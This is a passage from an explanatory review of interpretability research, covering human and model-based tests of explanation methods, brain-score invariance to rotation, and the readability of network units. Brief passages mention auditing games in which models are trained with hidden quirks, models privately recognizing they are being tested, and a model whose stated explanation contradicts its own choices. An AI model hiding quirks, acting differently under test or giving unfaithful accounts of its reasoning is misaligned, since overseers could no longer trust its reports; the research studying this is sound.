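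The Utility ratios are hard to compare across tasks because their upper limits differ. In the last leaf session, people without explanations correctly predicted 78.6 percent of the labels, so perfect predictions would have given a Utility of only 1.27. The limit for the last husky-or-wolf session was 1.59.

No method clearly helped with the foxes. The study could easily have missed a gain of a few points, since each condition had only about 30 people, who made 21 guesses apiece. But it would have detected a gain close to the 21 points that Grad-CAM added in the last husky-or-wolf session.

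The maps may have failed because they were unfaithful to the network. Colin and colleagues checked this with Deletion, a common faithfulness metric that removes the pixels a method ranks highest and measures how far the network's score falls. Deletion scores did not explain why the maps failed on the foxes. On the other two tasks, some of the least useful methods had some of the best Deletion scores, and the overall relationship between usefulness and Deletion score was weak and possibly negative.

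This is a problem for anyone who uses such a metric to choose explanations for users. It is weaker evidence about faithfulness itself, because Deletion measures faithfulness imperfectly. The metric has to replace the removed pixels with something, and it gives better scores to attribution methods that use the same replacement internally.

Colin and colleagues think the maps failed on the foxes because a map shows which parts of an image the network uses but not which features of those parts matter. A map may highlight the ears of both foxes without showing whether their width or their pointedness matters. Methods were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike, which supports this explanation. But the study had only three tasks, so other differences between them could explain the pattern. In *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024) took up the idea with methods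 that extract the concepts a network uses as well as the locations.

### Language models that explain their own answers

A language model can state in words what a heat map leaves out, and people can ask it for an explanation without special tools. Several 2026 studies tested whether these self-explanations help predict what the model will do next. Most used other language models as predictors, but Hong and Roth also tested 28 people.

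The participants saw a yes-or-no question, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and the answer OpenAI's GPT-4 had given. They then predicted GPT-4's answer to a related question, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a sports car. In a second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer. Their instructions were to predict the model's answer, not to give their own.

Accuracy rose from 61.4 percent to 63.4 percent with explanations. With 700 predictions in each phase, that is about 14 more correct guesses, which could be due to chance. Practice could also have contributed, because the phase with explanations came second. Average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. A researcher who only asked people how well they understood the model would have concluded that the explanations worked very well.

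Participants' comments help explain the small gain. People did well when an explanation stated a rule that also applied to the new question, but sometimes a persuasive detail misled them. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant inferred that the model would call police officers' work dangerous. Hong and Roth cite this as an explanation that persuades without indicating what the model will answer.

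The language models that Hong and Roth used as predictors gained far more from explanations than people did. A weaker model gained about 30 points on average and a stronger one about 15. Part of the gain may come from the models guessing more often when given explanations. Without explanations, the weaker model's accuracy on one type of question was 40.5 percent, below the 50 percent expected by chance, and Hong and Roth separately report how often each model made a guess at all. On the questions that people also answered, the model and human predictions agreed only about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. In their abstract, Hong and Roth report consistent improvements for both people and models, which somewhat overstates the human result.

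The largest of these studies, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), used language models instead of people to make the predictions. It tested 18 language models on 7,000 pairs of cases about subjects such as heart disease, staff turnover and moral dilemmas. The cases in each pair differed in at most two details, such as a patient's age and type of chest pain. Five other language models received the tested model's answer to the first case and predicted its answer to the second, both with and without its explanation.

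Explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, depending on the model that was explaining itself. Mayne and colleagues also divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80 to 86 percent, the normalized gain is 6 of the 20 remaining points, or 30 percent. In the study it ranged from 11 to 37 percent. It cannot always reach 100 percent, because some models answer the same question differently on different attempts. For one model, even a predictor that always gave the model's most likely answer would have reached only 78 percent.

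Depending on the model, 5 to 15 percent of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that they led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on into four men and swerving into four women. It chose to drive on, explaining that it avoids intervening when the numbers are equal. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve into the men, although its explanation implied that it would drive on again.

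A self-explanation might help because it contains information about the model or merely useful information about the case. To find out, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations were slightly better. For OpenAI's GPT-5 family, the normalized gain was 35.9 percent with the model's own explanations and 31.7 percent with the substitutes. Across all five model families, the substitutes provided roughly 90 percent or more of the benefit.

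Mayne and colleagues treat the difference as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. They may be right, but their figures show that an outside model can provide most of the useful information without any access to how the tested model works.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found something similar with questions about short passages of text. GPT-5-mini saw one question about a passage and a model's answer, then predicted the model's answer to another question about it. When GPT-5-mini also saw the chain of thought, the reasoning the model wrote before answering, it predicted the model's exact answer 18 to 24 points more often. But reasoning from Meta's Llama 3 still gave a gain of 18.2 points when used to predict other models' answers, compared with 24.0 for Llama 3's own.

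In the same experiment, the gain depended heavily on the form of the explanation. Naming the sentence that most influenced the answer, according to an attribution method, added 10 to 17 points. Naming the most influential word or phrase added almost nothing. When a language model rewrote the attribution results as more fluent prose, the gain was only about 2 points. Explanations that the model wrote after answering added 3 to 4 points, far less than its chain of thought. In Hong and Roth's earlier study, these two kinds of self-explanation helped the predictor models about equally, so a ranking of explanation types may not carry over to other questions.

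### Tools that read a model's internal activity

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether sparse autoencoders and two newer tools help a predictor. One newer tool answers questions about a model's internal activity, and the other describes that activity in plain language. They used surprising behavior that nobody had planted, mostly from real conversations with users.

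In one case, Google's Gemma 3 explained code containing a function called randomNum, whose inputs were named "max" and "min". The function could return numbers higher than "max", but Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses. When the inputs had the neutral names "a" and "b", it made this mistake in only 1 of 30.

Karvonen and colleagues used thousands of such experiments to write claims that a particular edit to a prompt would change how often a behavior occurred. A claim counted as true if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15 points. A predictor, usually Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, read the conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some conditions it could also consult one of the tools.

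None of the tools helped the predictor make better predictions. Karvonen and colleagues scored it by how often it gave a true claim a higher probability than a false one. For claims about Gemma, the tools changed this score by between −0.012 and +0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1, and no change was statistically significant. The results were similar with a second target model and with predictors from OpenAI and Google.

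The predictor used the tools, and their output sometimes changed its answers, but the helpful and misleading cases canceled out. The tools usually detected both the detail that the edit would change and the behavior in question, but hardly ever a causal link between them. When the edit changed the behavior, the plain-language tool's output explicitly included the cause in only 0.6 percent of cases.

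Even when the same kinds of tools don't help people predict a model's everyday mistakes, they can help people find its hidden quirks. In an auditing game, researchers train a model to have a hidden quirk, such as a secret word, and check whether a tool helps an investigator discover it. The tools clearly help in these tests, and Karvonen and colleagues suggest that this is because the training leaves unusual concepts in the model's activity that appear nowhere in the prompt. When a model misreads ordinary code, the cause is already in the prompt, and the difficulty is working out which detail matters.

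Anyone who can run the model can answer this test's questions without a tool, by editing the prompt and seeing what happens. Karvonen and colleagues defend the test as practice for cases that can't be checked this way, such as whether a model privately recognized that it was being tested. On that view, failure on the checkable cases is a reason for caution about the others. Tools that can alter the model's activity might still succeed, but the study excluded them because altering the activity would come close to running the experiment.

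### Language models in place of people

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use language models in place of human participants. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework for doing this with concept-based explanations. These explanations list the concepts that matter to a classifier, often by naming the words that activate each one most strongly. Sparse autoencoders are one way to find the concepts.

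The procedure resembles the one Colin and colleagues used with people. The stand-in model, called a simulator, reads a description of the task, sees example texts with the classifier's labels and explanations, and then predicts labels for new texts shown without explanations. Running 24,560 versions of the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini cost about $7. The rankings of explanation methods were consistent across simulators, but Poché and colleagues caution that simulators do not replace studies with real people.

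*Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, a September 2026 paper with the same lead author, reported a flaw in this approach. It repeated the earlier work with four simulators and six sets of texts, including film reviews and short biographies. It also added explanations in two other forms, heat-map-style word scores and ordinary sentences. For three of the four simulators, concept explanations usually raised accuracy by only one to three points, and the other kinds helped less. For the fourth, Llama 3.1, most explanations lowered accuracy.

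Poché and colleagues suspected that the simulators were labeling the texts themselves instead of predicting the classifier's labels. The clearest evidence came from film reviews. By design, the classifier had labeled half the reviews in the test correctly and half incorrectly, so a simulator that labeled every review correctly would match it only half the time. With only a description of the task, the simulators gave the correct label more than 90 percent of the time. Even with explanations, they matched the classifier only 45 to 53 percent of the time, no better than chance.

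On several other sets, simulators matched the classifier more than 70 percent of the time without seeing any explanations or examples of its labels. A simulator that labeled every text correctly would have matched it only 50 percent of the time, so the simulators must also have given the same wrong label for at least 40 percent of the texts the classifier got wrong. Presumably the same ambiguous texts misled both models, so a high score in such a test can result from shared mistakes.

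The quality of the explanations hardly affected the scores. For a classifier that sorted biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, a sparse autoencoder described the dentist class with words such as "teeth" and "dentistry". Another method gave only words that suggested someone was not a dentist, such as "professor" and "scholarship". Both methods averaged 0.712. Explicitly telling the simulator to copy the classifier, even where the two disagreed, generally lowered its scores.

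ConSim guarded against this by replacing class names with labels such as "Class_1", so the simulator had to work out what each label meant from the examples and explanations. To test the safeguard, Poché and colleagues made up an explanation that only gave each label's original name, for example that "Class_0" goes with "surgeon". This explanation contains no information about how the classifier works, but it beat every real method because the safeguard rewarded explanations for giving away the hidden names.

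The simulators in these results had at most 15 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The tasks were familiar, and the simulators could easily solve them on their own. Explanations made the most difference on the hardest task, telling apart similar emotions such as anger and annoyance. Poché and colleagues note that their evidence does not prove the simulators ignored the explanations.

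The flaw affects some automated tests more than others. A simulator's raw accuracy means little when it can do the task itself. A better measure is how much its accuracy improves when it is given explanations, because this excludes what it could already predict. Mayne and colleagues measured this improvement, so the gains they found cannot come from predictors that ignored the explanations. The gains can still come from information the explanations give about the case, as their experiment with substitute explanations suggests.

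Failure to find a gain is harder to interpret, because a simulator that ignores a good explanation gets the same result as one that reads a useless explanation. This is less of a worry for the study by Karvonen and colleagues, because their predictors were much stronger models that changed their answers in response to the tools. The predictors also could not make the prediction by solving the coding question themselves, since the right answer does not show whether renaming two inputs will change Gemma's mistake.

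None of this shows that people would respond to explanations as the models do. Of these 2026 teams, only Hong and Roth tested both people and models, and their human participants gained 2 points while the model predictors gained 15 to 30. Automated tests are still useful for narrowing a long list of explanation methods, especially if researchers include many of the network's mistakes, use several simulators, and add an uninformative explanation that a good test should rank last. People can then test the few remaining methods, at a cost that Colin and colleagues put at about $50 per method for each task.

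## Can a brain score tell a readable representation from an unreadable one?

A layer is readable, as the term is used here, if a person can look at what activates each unit and name it. Brain scores usually come from ridge regression, which can't detect this property. Rotating a readable layer scrambles it, because every unit becomes a mixture of the old ones, but the brain score stays exactly the same.

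### Why rotation leaves the score unchanged

As before, X is the table of unit activities, y is a voxel's responses and I is the identity matrix. A rotation is a square matrix Q with QQᵀ = I. Each column of the new table XQ is a weighted sum of the columns of X.

In matrix form, the quantity that the ridge weights w minimize is

‖y − Xw‖² + λ‖w‖²

where ‖·‖² means the sum of the squared entries. Now give the rotated table the weights Qᵀw. The predictions are the same as before, and so is the penalty:

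XQ(Qᵀw) = X(QQᵀ)w = Xw

‖Qᵀw‖² = wᵀQQᵀw = ‖w‖²

Every choice of weights for the old table therefore has a counterpart for the new one with the same error and penalty, and vice versa. If w is best for X, then Qᵀw is best for XQ. A new photograph with activities x becomes xQ, and its predicted response is still xQQᵀw = xw. This holds for every λ, so the best λ is also the same. The brain score is therefore identical for every voxel, whatever the recordings are.

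The proof requires a penalty that depends only on the sum of the squared weights. Lasso regression instead penalizes the sum of their absolute values. If a voxel follows a single unit, its weights might be (1, 0), with a lasso penalty of 1. After a 45-degree rotation, the weights become (0.71, −0.71), and the penalty rises to 1.41. Lasso therefore favors a basis in which a few units are enough to predict each voxel.

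Rescaling is another exception. Researchers often divide each unit's activity by its standard deviation before the fit. Suppose one unit has twice the standard deviation of another and the two are uncorrelated. Rescaling halves the first relative to the second. A 45-degree rotation replaces the units with two mixtures that vary equally, so rescaling no longer changes their relative size, and ridge regression can give a different result than it did before the rotation. Without a penalty, rescaling makes no difference because the regression weights can adjust to compensate.

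Many alternatives to regression are also unaffected by rotation. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) lists several, including representational similarity analysis (RSA). RSA gives exactly the same result after rotation when it uses ordinary distances or angles between patterns, but only approximately the same result when it uses correlations, because a correlation first subtracts each pattern's average across units, and rotation changes that average.

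### A dog unit and an outdoors unit

Suppose a layer has two units. One is active when a photograph contains a dog, and the other when the scene is outdoors. A rotation by 45 degrees replaces them with

A = (dog + outdoors) / √2

B = (outdoors − dog) / √2

Suppose also that the regression gives a voxel a weight of 2 for "dog" and 1 for "outdoors". For the rotated units, the weights become 3/√2 ≈ 2.12 for A and −1/√2 ≈ −0.71 for B. The squared weights add up to 5 in both cases.

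| Photograph | Dog | Outdoors | A | B | Predicted response, either basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beagle on a lawn | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 | 3 |
| Beagle on a sofa | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 2 |
| Empty lawn | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Teapot on a shelf | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A person can name the original units after seeing a few photographs, but the new units, A and B, have no simple names. Unit A responds equally to a beagle on a sofa and to an empty lawn, and unit B doesn't respond to either a beagle on a lawn or a teapot on a shelf. The predictions for the voxel are the same with either pair of units.

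The rotated layer still contains the same information, and anyone who knows the rotation can recover "dog" as (A − B)/√2. With two units, a person might guess this, but a rotation of the 2,048 units near the end of ResNet-50 has about 2.1 million independent angles. Adjusting the next layer's weights can undo the rotation, so the network can still give every photograph the same label. People could then predict its labels as well as before, but they could no longer read the layer's individual units.

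### Word embeddings with a similar match to the brain

Researchers rarely choose between a layer and a rotated copy of it. Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell made a more realistic comparison in 2012. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) summarizes it. Murphy and colleagues compressed statistics on which words occur together into word embeddings in two ways. Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the dimensions that capture the most variation, and usually gives every word some positive or negative value on every dimension. Non-negative sparse embedding describes each word with a few positive values and sets the rest to zero.

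The two kinds of embedding predicted fMRI signals and human behavior about equally well, but they differed greatly on word intrusion, a test of readability. A person sees several words that score high on one dimension and one word that does not, and tries to pick out the intruder. If the dimension stands for something recognizable, such as tools or fruit, the intruder is obvious. Precision was 46.33 percent for SVD with 300 dimensions and 92.33 percent for the sparse embedding.

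These embeddings differ by more than a rotation. The sparse method does not have to use perpendicular dimensions, and its restrictions can change the distances between words. The proof above therefore did not guarantee equal fMRI scores, and noisy recordings could have hidden a small difference. We also can't attribute all of the gain in readability to the choice of axes. Even so, someone choosing an embedding by its fMRI score alone would have little reason to pick the one that people read twice as accurately.

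The gain can be smaller. Klindt and colleagues also describe a 2015 study in which Faruqui and colleagues applied sparse coding to existing embeddings. People's accuracy on the word intrusion task rose from 57 to 71 percent, and their agreement with one another rose from 70 to 77 percent.

### Matching brains one unit at a time

A defender of brain correspondence can reply that ridge regression is too permissive, and that researchers should compare individual units with individual neurons or voxels. Khosla and Williams developed soft matching for this purpose. When a network and a brain region have the same number of units, the soft-matching score is the average correlation between partners under the best one-to-one pairing. When the numbers differ, units can split their share of the match among several partners. The score is

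s = max Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ rᵢⱼ

where rᵢⱼ is the correlation between unit i and voxel j, and Pᵢⱼ is the weight of that pair. All units must receive the same total weight, and so must all voxels.

The equal shares prevent a misleading result. A simpler rule pairs each unit with its best match, even if other units have the same match. Khosla and Williams built two small networks with nothing in common and a larger one containing copies of the units from both. Under the simpler rule, each small network matches the large one perfectly, while soft matching scores each at only 50 percent.

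In the dog example, suppose one voxel follows "dog" and another follows "outdoors". Soft matching gives the original layer a score of 1 and the rotated layer a score of 0.71, so it detects the scrambling, which ridge regression does not.

Khosla and Williams also applied soft matching to fMRI recordings of four people who each saw 1,000 photographs three times. They compared four image classifiers with three streams of visual processing in the brain. With ridge regression, all the combinations of model and stream ranked similarly. With soft matching, the classifiers matched the ventral stream best, as one would expect, because they were trained to recognize objects and that stream supports object recognition. Within that stream, convolutional networks, such as ResNet-50, scored higher than transformers.

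Unit matching makes sense only if different systems tend to develop the same axes. Khosla and Williams tested this by gradually rotating one network's axes and comparing it with another network. The match between image networks declined as the rotation increased, even when the networks had different designs or training datasets. Researchers call axes that recur across systems "privileged."

Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) asked in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* whether the tuning of neurons in the brain is arbitrary or privileged. According to the summary by de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, the published study found privileged axes in vision and hearing, both in networks and in the sensory cortex. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) argues that the constraints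 of a task force such axes to emerge.

Soft matching still does not measure readability, because it scores axes by how closely they resemble the brain's. If the two voxels in the example followed the mixtures A and B instead, the scrambled layer would score 1 and the readable one 0.71. The measure can stand in for readability only where the brain's axes are readable. Some are, such as neurons in the primary visual cortex that respond to edges at a particular angle. But many neurons in the frontal lobes of macaques respond to several aspects of a task at once, and their tuning shifts with context. A voxel can also be hard to read, because each of its neurons may respond to something different.

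### The test on language models

De Varda and colleagues tested 12 language models against brain recordings and properties that people can name. They studied the residual stream, a running total to which each block of the model adds its output. For every voxel, they found the unit that best correlated with it, then measured the correlation on held-out passages. They did this with the model's own units and again after random rotations.

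The recordings came from the short-passage dataset that Feghhi and colleagues had reanalyzed, which covers two experiments and nine people. Rotation reduced the average correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in the other, and all 12 models did worse in both. De Varda and colleagues let several voxels choose the same unit, the simpler rule that Khosla and Williams criticized. This rule can't explain the drop, because a rotated layer has as many units as the original.

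The same rotations also weakened the match between single units and named properties of language, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a made-up word has the right ending, and how pleasant or exciting people find a word's meaning. The model's own units matched these properties better than rotated ones in 9 to 12 of the 12 models, depending on the type of property. So in these models, the original axes match both the brain and human descriptions better than chance.

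This is the best evidence that a unit-by-unit brain score carries some information about readability, though not much. A thoroughly scrambled layer kept 83 percent of its match with the brain in the first experiment and 73 percent in the second, and the differences between two unrelated models could easily be larger than these drops. A low score could mean either that the model had unreadable units or that it had the wrong information.

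De Varda and colleagues also searched for the rotation that gave the best match. It matched better than the model's own units for every model and every target, by a wide margin for the named properties and a smaller one for the brain. A single rotation fitted to all 16 tasks on named properties did about as well as a separate one for each. Language models therefore have a basis that fits these properties much better than their own units do. A useful next step would be to ask people whether the axes of the rotation that best fits the voxels are easier to name.

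In vision and hearing, the models' original axes come much closer to the best possible match than in language. De Varda and colleagues suggest that language may require the same units to carry many kinds of information at once. They also found that the advantage of these axes was close to zero before training and grew during training, so most of it is learned.

Readability and brain scores can also be related across models, without comparing units. Hebart (2026), in *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, analyzed which objects each of 162 vision models represented as similar and broke these similarities down into a small set of non-negative dimensions. Dimensions that recurred in many models were more interpretable than those specific to a single model. Models with more recurring dimensions also predicted activity in macaque IT more accurately.

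This is consistent with the rotation argument. Two layers that differ only by a rotation have the same distances between objects, so an analysis based on those distances would find the same dimensions in both. Hebart's result suggests that a high brain score may indicate that a layer contains information people can name, though it can't show whether any unit isolates that information. The evidence is a correlation across models, so something else about the models could explain both the high scores and the nameable information.

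### Can people read single units after all?

The rotation argument matters less in practice if a network's own units are already unreadable mixtures, because rotating them would then do little harm. Anthropic (2023) saw units roughly this way, concluding that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) distinguishes layers whose design encourages features to line up with units from those, such as word embeddings, in which one direction is as good as another. A function that the network applies to each unit separately can encourage this alignment, because it makes the choice of axes matter. In the example above, unit B has an activity of −0.71 for the beagle on a sofa. If the network replaces negative numbers with zero after the rotation, that value is lost, and the next layer can't fully undo the rotation.

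In late 2026, several researchers argued that units inside the blocks of language models, where such functions apply, are much more readable than people had thought. Cammarata recalls that in 2023 the median neuron in a small language model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and an automated project at OpenAI found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a much newer model, Cammarata treated each neuron's positive and negative activity as separate "poles". He estimated that roughly 90 percent of poles have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained.

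These percentages depend on what counts as one job. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" during training, and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata regards this as a single idea that has branched out, but a person who saw only the first and last examples might call them unrelated. Cammarata acknowledges that the figure also changes with how much weak activity one includes. The rise from 1.7 to 90 percent therefore reflects different models, tools and criteria, and does not measure improvement in the networks alone.

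Shone and Dunlap examined both what makes a neuron fire and what it contributes to the output. One neuron in Meta's Llama 3.1 fires for a password-cracking tool and for the writer of the fourth Gospel. The tool is called John the Ripper, and in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John". The neuron looks like a meaningless mixture when judged only by its inputs, and an automated description of when it fires did not mention the name.

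Brain scores can't measure this kind of readability because both ridge regression and unit matching use only a unit's activity across inputs. Either method would treat a neuron that always promotes "John" much like one that responds to two unrelated topics for no reason.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) say neurons are sparse, predictable and possible to describe concisely. inneratom-ai reports that when they kept only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the parts of a model used for each token, the model's prediction error rose by just 2.9 percent. inneratom-ai objects that all the paper's sparsity figures come from one model.

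Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used single neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally beat keyword and similarity searches but usually did less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. They steered a model's behavior about as well as trained methods did. The detection result is what one would expect if single neurons carry real meaning but some mixtures of neurons carry it more cleanly.

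The case for readable units has become much stronger, though it still rests partly on preliminary audits. This makes it more important that ridge regression can't detect a rotation of the units, because a rotation would destroy more readability. Even if Cammarata is right that Qwen3-32B's neurons are readable, thoroughly scrambling them with a rotation would leave their ridge-regression brain score exactly the same.

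### When is there only one sparse basis?

If many sets of axes fit the data equally well, a readable one may reflect the researcher's taste more than the network. In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) prove that under certain conditions only one set is possible, apart from the order and scale of the units. They assume that inputs arise from hidden variables, such as "dog" and "outdoors", and ask when a network trained to classify the inputs will recover those variables.

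With enough units, the best classifier recovers the variables up to a linear mixture, but each unit may still mix several variables. In one setting with exactly as many units as variables, Zhou and Klindt add two main conditions: activity can't be negative, and the network keeps its total activity low. Each unit then encodes exactly one variable.

In the dog example, rotating by 45 degrees gives unit B a negative activity for the beagle on a sofa, so the first condition rules out that rotation. A unit could still add "dog" and "outdoors" without going negative. But if the two vary independently, their sum has a higher average activity for the same amount of variation, so the second condition favors keeping them in separate units.

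Zhou and Klindt checked this with artificial data, training networks with and without the restriction to non-negative activity. All the networks recovered the variables almost perfectly up to a linear mixture. Only those with non-negative units learned to give each variable its own unit, and only when the variables were sparse and non-negative. An ordinary regression could have predicted the variables about equally well from any of these networks, so it would not have shown the difference.

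Real networks probably have many more features than units, so not every feature can have its own unit. The features can still be uniquely recovered from a layer's activity if only a few are active at once. Suppose every input has at most k active features, and each feature adds its own direction to the layer's activity. Two different sets of active features can produce the same activity only if some combination of at most 2k directions adds up to zero. If no such combination exists, the activity determines the features.

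For example, a layer with two units could represent "dog" as (1, 0), "outdoors" as (0, 1) and "fur" as (0.71, 0.71). These patterns are unambiguous if only one feature is active at a time, but if two can be active together, a dog outdoors may produce exactly the same pattern as fur, and no method can tell them apart from the activity alone.

Zhou and Klindt think this explains why sparse autoencoders, which search for such directions, work. The theorem guarantees that the features can be recovered, but a particular autoencoder may not find them, and people may not have names for them.

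Rotation does not affect this kind of recovery, because it turns all the feature directions together and leaves the same few features active for each input. In principle, someone with a good sparse autoencoder could read the scrambled layer as easily as the original. Brain scores ignore rotation, which matters to anyone who wants to read the units directly, as Cammarata recommends, but not to someone using such an autoencoder.

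## Do networks that judge images as people do have features people can read?

If networks that resemble people had more readable features, AI researchers would have a reason to care whether networks match the brain. Nearly all the evidence so far compares networks with people's behavior, not their brains.

### The forced-choice test

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) introduced a way to test whether people can understand the units inside an image network. Participants see nine images that activate a unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly. They then see two new photographs, one from each end of the unit's activation range, and pick the one that activates it strongly, which they would get right 50 percent of the time by guessing.

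Ten people took this test on InceptionV1. They were right 92 percent of the time when the example images were photographs, and 82 percent of the time when they were synthetic images built to activate the unit as strongly as possible. In a second experiment with 23 people, experts on such networks did no better than laypeople. Borowski and colleagues reported that they were often surprised that participants found the right photograph, and could not explain how participants did it.

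Zimmermann and colleagues then gave the test to more than 1,900 people, using 767 units from nine networks. With photographs as examples, people scored about 80 percent on every network. The team also checked whether networks that behave more like people are more readable. They compared readability with each network's accuracy on ImageNet and with how closely its decisions agreed with people's on the same images. Neither measure was associated with higher readability.

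The scores of about 80 percent also depended on using photographs that produced extreme activity in a unit. When the new photographs came from around the 99th percentile of the unit's activity instead of the very top, accuracy fell sharply, and with synthetic examples it fell almost to chance. People may therefore recognize what activates a unit most but misjudge how it responds to more ordinary images.

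Julien Colin, who led the 2021 heat-map study, also led a team that later found a flaw in the test. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) point out that people can find the answer by elimination. If the weakly activating images show corn and one of the new photographs also does, people can tell that the other photograph is correct without knowing what the unit responds to.

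To measure how much this matters, they replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of each unit's range, which contain almost no information about what the unit detects. People still scored 60.0 percent on ResNet-50 and 53.6 percent on ViT-B/32, a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a grid of patches). Both scores were significantly above the 50 percent expected by chance.

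Zimmermann and colleagues had scored ResNet-50 at 83 percent and ViT-B/32 at 80 percent. The order reverses when the scores are measured from the new baselines, because ViT-B/32 is 26.4 points above its baseline and ResNet-50 is 23 points above its own. But ResNet-50 also had less room above its baseline, 40 points compared with 46.4, so both networks gained about 57 percent of what was possible. The control experiment therefore shows that the old test can't rank these two networks, but it doesn't show that ViT-B/32 is more readable. Different baselines could also have hidden a real link between readability and human-like behavior in the earlier study.

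### Pointing at features and naming them

Colin and colleagues designed two new tasks in which participants could not find the answer by ruling out a wrong one. In both, participants saw a synthetic image of a feature, nine photographs that activated it strongly, and heat maps showing where in each photograph it was active. In the pointing task, they clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. In the naming task, they described the feature in a short sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers analyzed about 13,400 responses from 377 people who passed attention checks.

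The study compared six vision transformers. Two, ViT-S and ViT-B, learned from labeled photographs, which is called supervised training. The other four were foundation models, which are trained on very large datasets so that they can be adapted to many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learn from images alone, while CLIP and SigLIP learn to match images with captions. All but ViT-S were the same size.

The features came from sparse autoencoders trained on a late layer of each model. To make the comparison fair, Colin and colleagues showed every model the same 559 photographs and, for each photograph, tested the three features that mattered most to the model's prediction. This produced about 5,900 features across the six models.

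They scored each click against a heat map of the new photograph. Let p be the share of pixels with lower values than the clicked pixel, and p_μ the share with values lower than the map's average. The score is

s = 0.5 × p / p_μ, if p is below p_μ

s = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − p_μ) / (1 − p_μ), otherwise

For example, if the average lies at the 80th percentile, a click at the 90th percentile scores 0.75 and a click at the 40th scores 0.25. Colin and colleagues treat 0.5 as chance.

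They scored the descriptions in two ways. Plausibility is CLIP's score for how well a description matches close-ups of the feature in the nine photographs. Unrelated descriptions average 0.19. Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature. The table gives the results, with pointing scores multiplied by 100.

| Model | Training | Pointing | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
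|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (smaller) | Labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Captions | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Captions | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

Every foundation model was less readable than ViT-B on all three measures. People's confidence was a poor guide to readability, since they were most confident about DINOv2, which came last in pointing and agreement.

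The naming result is more secure than the click result. Colin and colleagues rescored the descriptions with six other models in place of CLIP, and each time both supervised models beat all four foundation models. When they rescored the clicks with a different kind of heat map, ViT-B stayed first, but its lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S fell below both DINOv3 and CLIP.

In the pointing task, too, people might take a shortcut by clicking on the main object whatever they have learned about the feature. This would favor models whose features lie on that object. Colin and colleagues did not report a version of the task with uninformative examples, the control that had exposed the flaw in the old test. The naming task offers some reassurance, because it involves no clicking and gave broadly similar rankings.

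The evidence does not yet show that foundation models in general are less readable, because the comparison at equal size includes only one supervised model. Supervised training also teaches a model to sort photographs into classes that people have already named, which may help it in a test where people put features into words.

### What went with readability

Colin and colleagues next looked for properties of the six models that correlated with readability. They began with performance on three tasks: classifying photographs, labeling the regions of a scene, and telling which parts of an image belong to the same object.

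They also measured locality, which is how far a feature's activity concentrates on a small part of the image. For a heat map with n pixels and values x, they used

H = (√n − ‖x‖₁ / ‖x‖₂) / (√n − 1)

where ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the values and ‖x‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. In a map of four pixels, H is 1 if only one is active, about 0.59 if two are equally active, and 0 if all four are.

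The remaining measures compared the models with people. One measured how much a model and people rely on the same regions of an image. The others used similarity judgments. In the THINGS dataset, people see three objects and choose the odd one out, and a model does well if its representations imply the same choices. Many of these judgments are coarse, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. Fine-grained judgments concern smaller differences, such as those between two species of butterfly. A second dataset, Levels, contains both kinds.

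The table shows the correlations across the six models. An asterisk marks those that were statistically significant.

| Property of the model | With pointing | With plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | −0.48 | −0.60 |
| Labeling regions | −0.54 | −0.77 |
| Grouping parts of objects | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Locality | 0.91* | 0.99* |
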